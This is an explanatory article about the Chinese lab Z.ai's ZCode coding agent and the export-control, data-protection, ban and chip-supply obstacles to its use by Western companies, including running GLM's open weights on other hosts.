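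Labs are also rushing because a basic agent now takes few people and little time to build. Xiaomi needed five people and two weeks, and DeepSeek made its first release about twelve weeks after advertising jobs. Even an uncertain benefit can justify so little effort. 雷峰网 argues that a lab without its own harness risks becoming a mere utility inside other companies' products. That was Z.ai's position in early 2026, and Xiaomi likewise said it wanted to combine "model + agent", according to 东方财富网's *小米进入Coding Agent领域 正式发布AI编程助手MiMo Code* (2026). A wish for independence fits the release of free tools better than a wish for subscriptions or user data does.

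### What the Entity List forbids

TechCentral.ie's *Chinese Z.ai launches ZCode, challenges Cursor and Claude Code* (2026) took ZCode as a sign that Chinese labs are looking abroad. Z.ai is at a disadvantage there because, unlike most of its Chinese rivals, it is on the US Entity List. The Commerce Department added it in January 2025, saying its AI research helped to modernise China's military.

Anyone sending a listed company goods, software or technology covered by American export rules needs a licence, which the department normally refuses. Sellers in other countries also need one if their product is subject to those rules, as Nvidia's chips are.

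The listing controls exports to Z.ai. It doesn't freeze the company's money, block payments to it or forbid Americans to buy from it. An American developer may install ZCode, subscribe to the GLM Coding Plan or download GLM's weights without breaking those export rules.

An American firm whose agent sends proprietary source code to Z.ai's servers may be making an export that needs a licence. The export rules cover unpublished software and technical information, and they can require a licence to send even ordinary business code to a listed company. Code that is already public is exempt. It is less clear how the rules apply to short extracts in a prompt, and the answer may depend on which company in Z.ai's group receives them. A cautious legal department could reject the hosted service for this reason alone.

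### Bans and the location of data

The best-known government bans on Chinese AI concern DeepSeek. Italy's data protection authority blocked its app in January 2025, and Taiwan and Australia soon barred it from government use. Officials may judge a similar service from Z.ai the same way, though these decisions don't automatically apply to it.

Private companies have bans too. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate hearing in May 2025 that employees weren't allowed to use DeepSeek's app, partly because of the risk that data would end up in China. Microsoft still offered DeepSeek's R1 model to its cloud customers, running it on its own servers rather than DeepSeek's.

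Developers made the same distinction when ZCode launched. One Hacker News commenter would not be comfortable sending customer data through OpenRouter or to Z.ai, but regarded Anthropic as generally accepted for commercial work. InsideOutSanta, who used GLM every day, was concerned about Z.ai but also about American companies, because the data they held might go to the highest bidder if they went bankrupt. This developer gave agents access to only part of the code, in a container with no passwords or customer data.

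That precaution would have limited the damage from ZCode's uploads, but it takes effort that a large company can't rely on every employee to make. The EU doesn't recognise China's data protection as equivalent to its own, so European companies also need additional safeguards before they send personal data there, including the names and email addresses in a Git history.

Z.ai was also absent from a 2026 analyst ranking of 12 coding-agent vendors, which named Anthropic, Cursor, GitHub and OpenAI as leaders. i-SCOOP attributes this to Z.ai's small presence among foreign businesses and to the Western perspective of such rankings. Large companies often use these rankings to shortlist vendors, so being left out can help keep a vendor small.

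### Chips

The Entity List makes it harder for Z.ai to serve foreign customers, even if they trust it. Without Nvidia's best chips, the company depends on Chinese manufacturers, which must also supply many other AI companies. Z.ai says chips are no longer its main short-term limit, but it still charges subscribers twice as many credits during peak hours. American labs are short of computing power too, but they can buy the best chips if they have the money.

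### Running GLM without Z.ai

The best answer to most of these objections is that GLM's weights are open. A company can run GLM on its own machines or rent it from a Western host such as Cloudflare, so its prompts don't go to Z.ai. This removes the obstacles of Chinese data law and the export of code to a listed company. With another host, the model also runs on that host's chips instead of Z.ai's. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* argues that open models become more attractive as the American government and American companies restrict access to American models.

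This works well for the model but only partly for ZCode, whose repository snapshots bypassed the model. A developer who had signed in to ZCode but rented GLM from an American host could probably have lost code in the same way. A rule that bans models because they are Chinese would also apply whatever server they ran on.

A company can now build ZCode from the published source, check what it sends and connect it to a Western host, or it can use GLM in OpenCode instead. Either way, it gives up the cheap GLM Coding Plan, which works only on Z.ai's servers. For now it must also do without GLM-5.4, because Z.ai hasn't released the weights.
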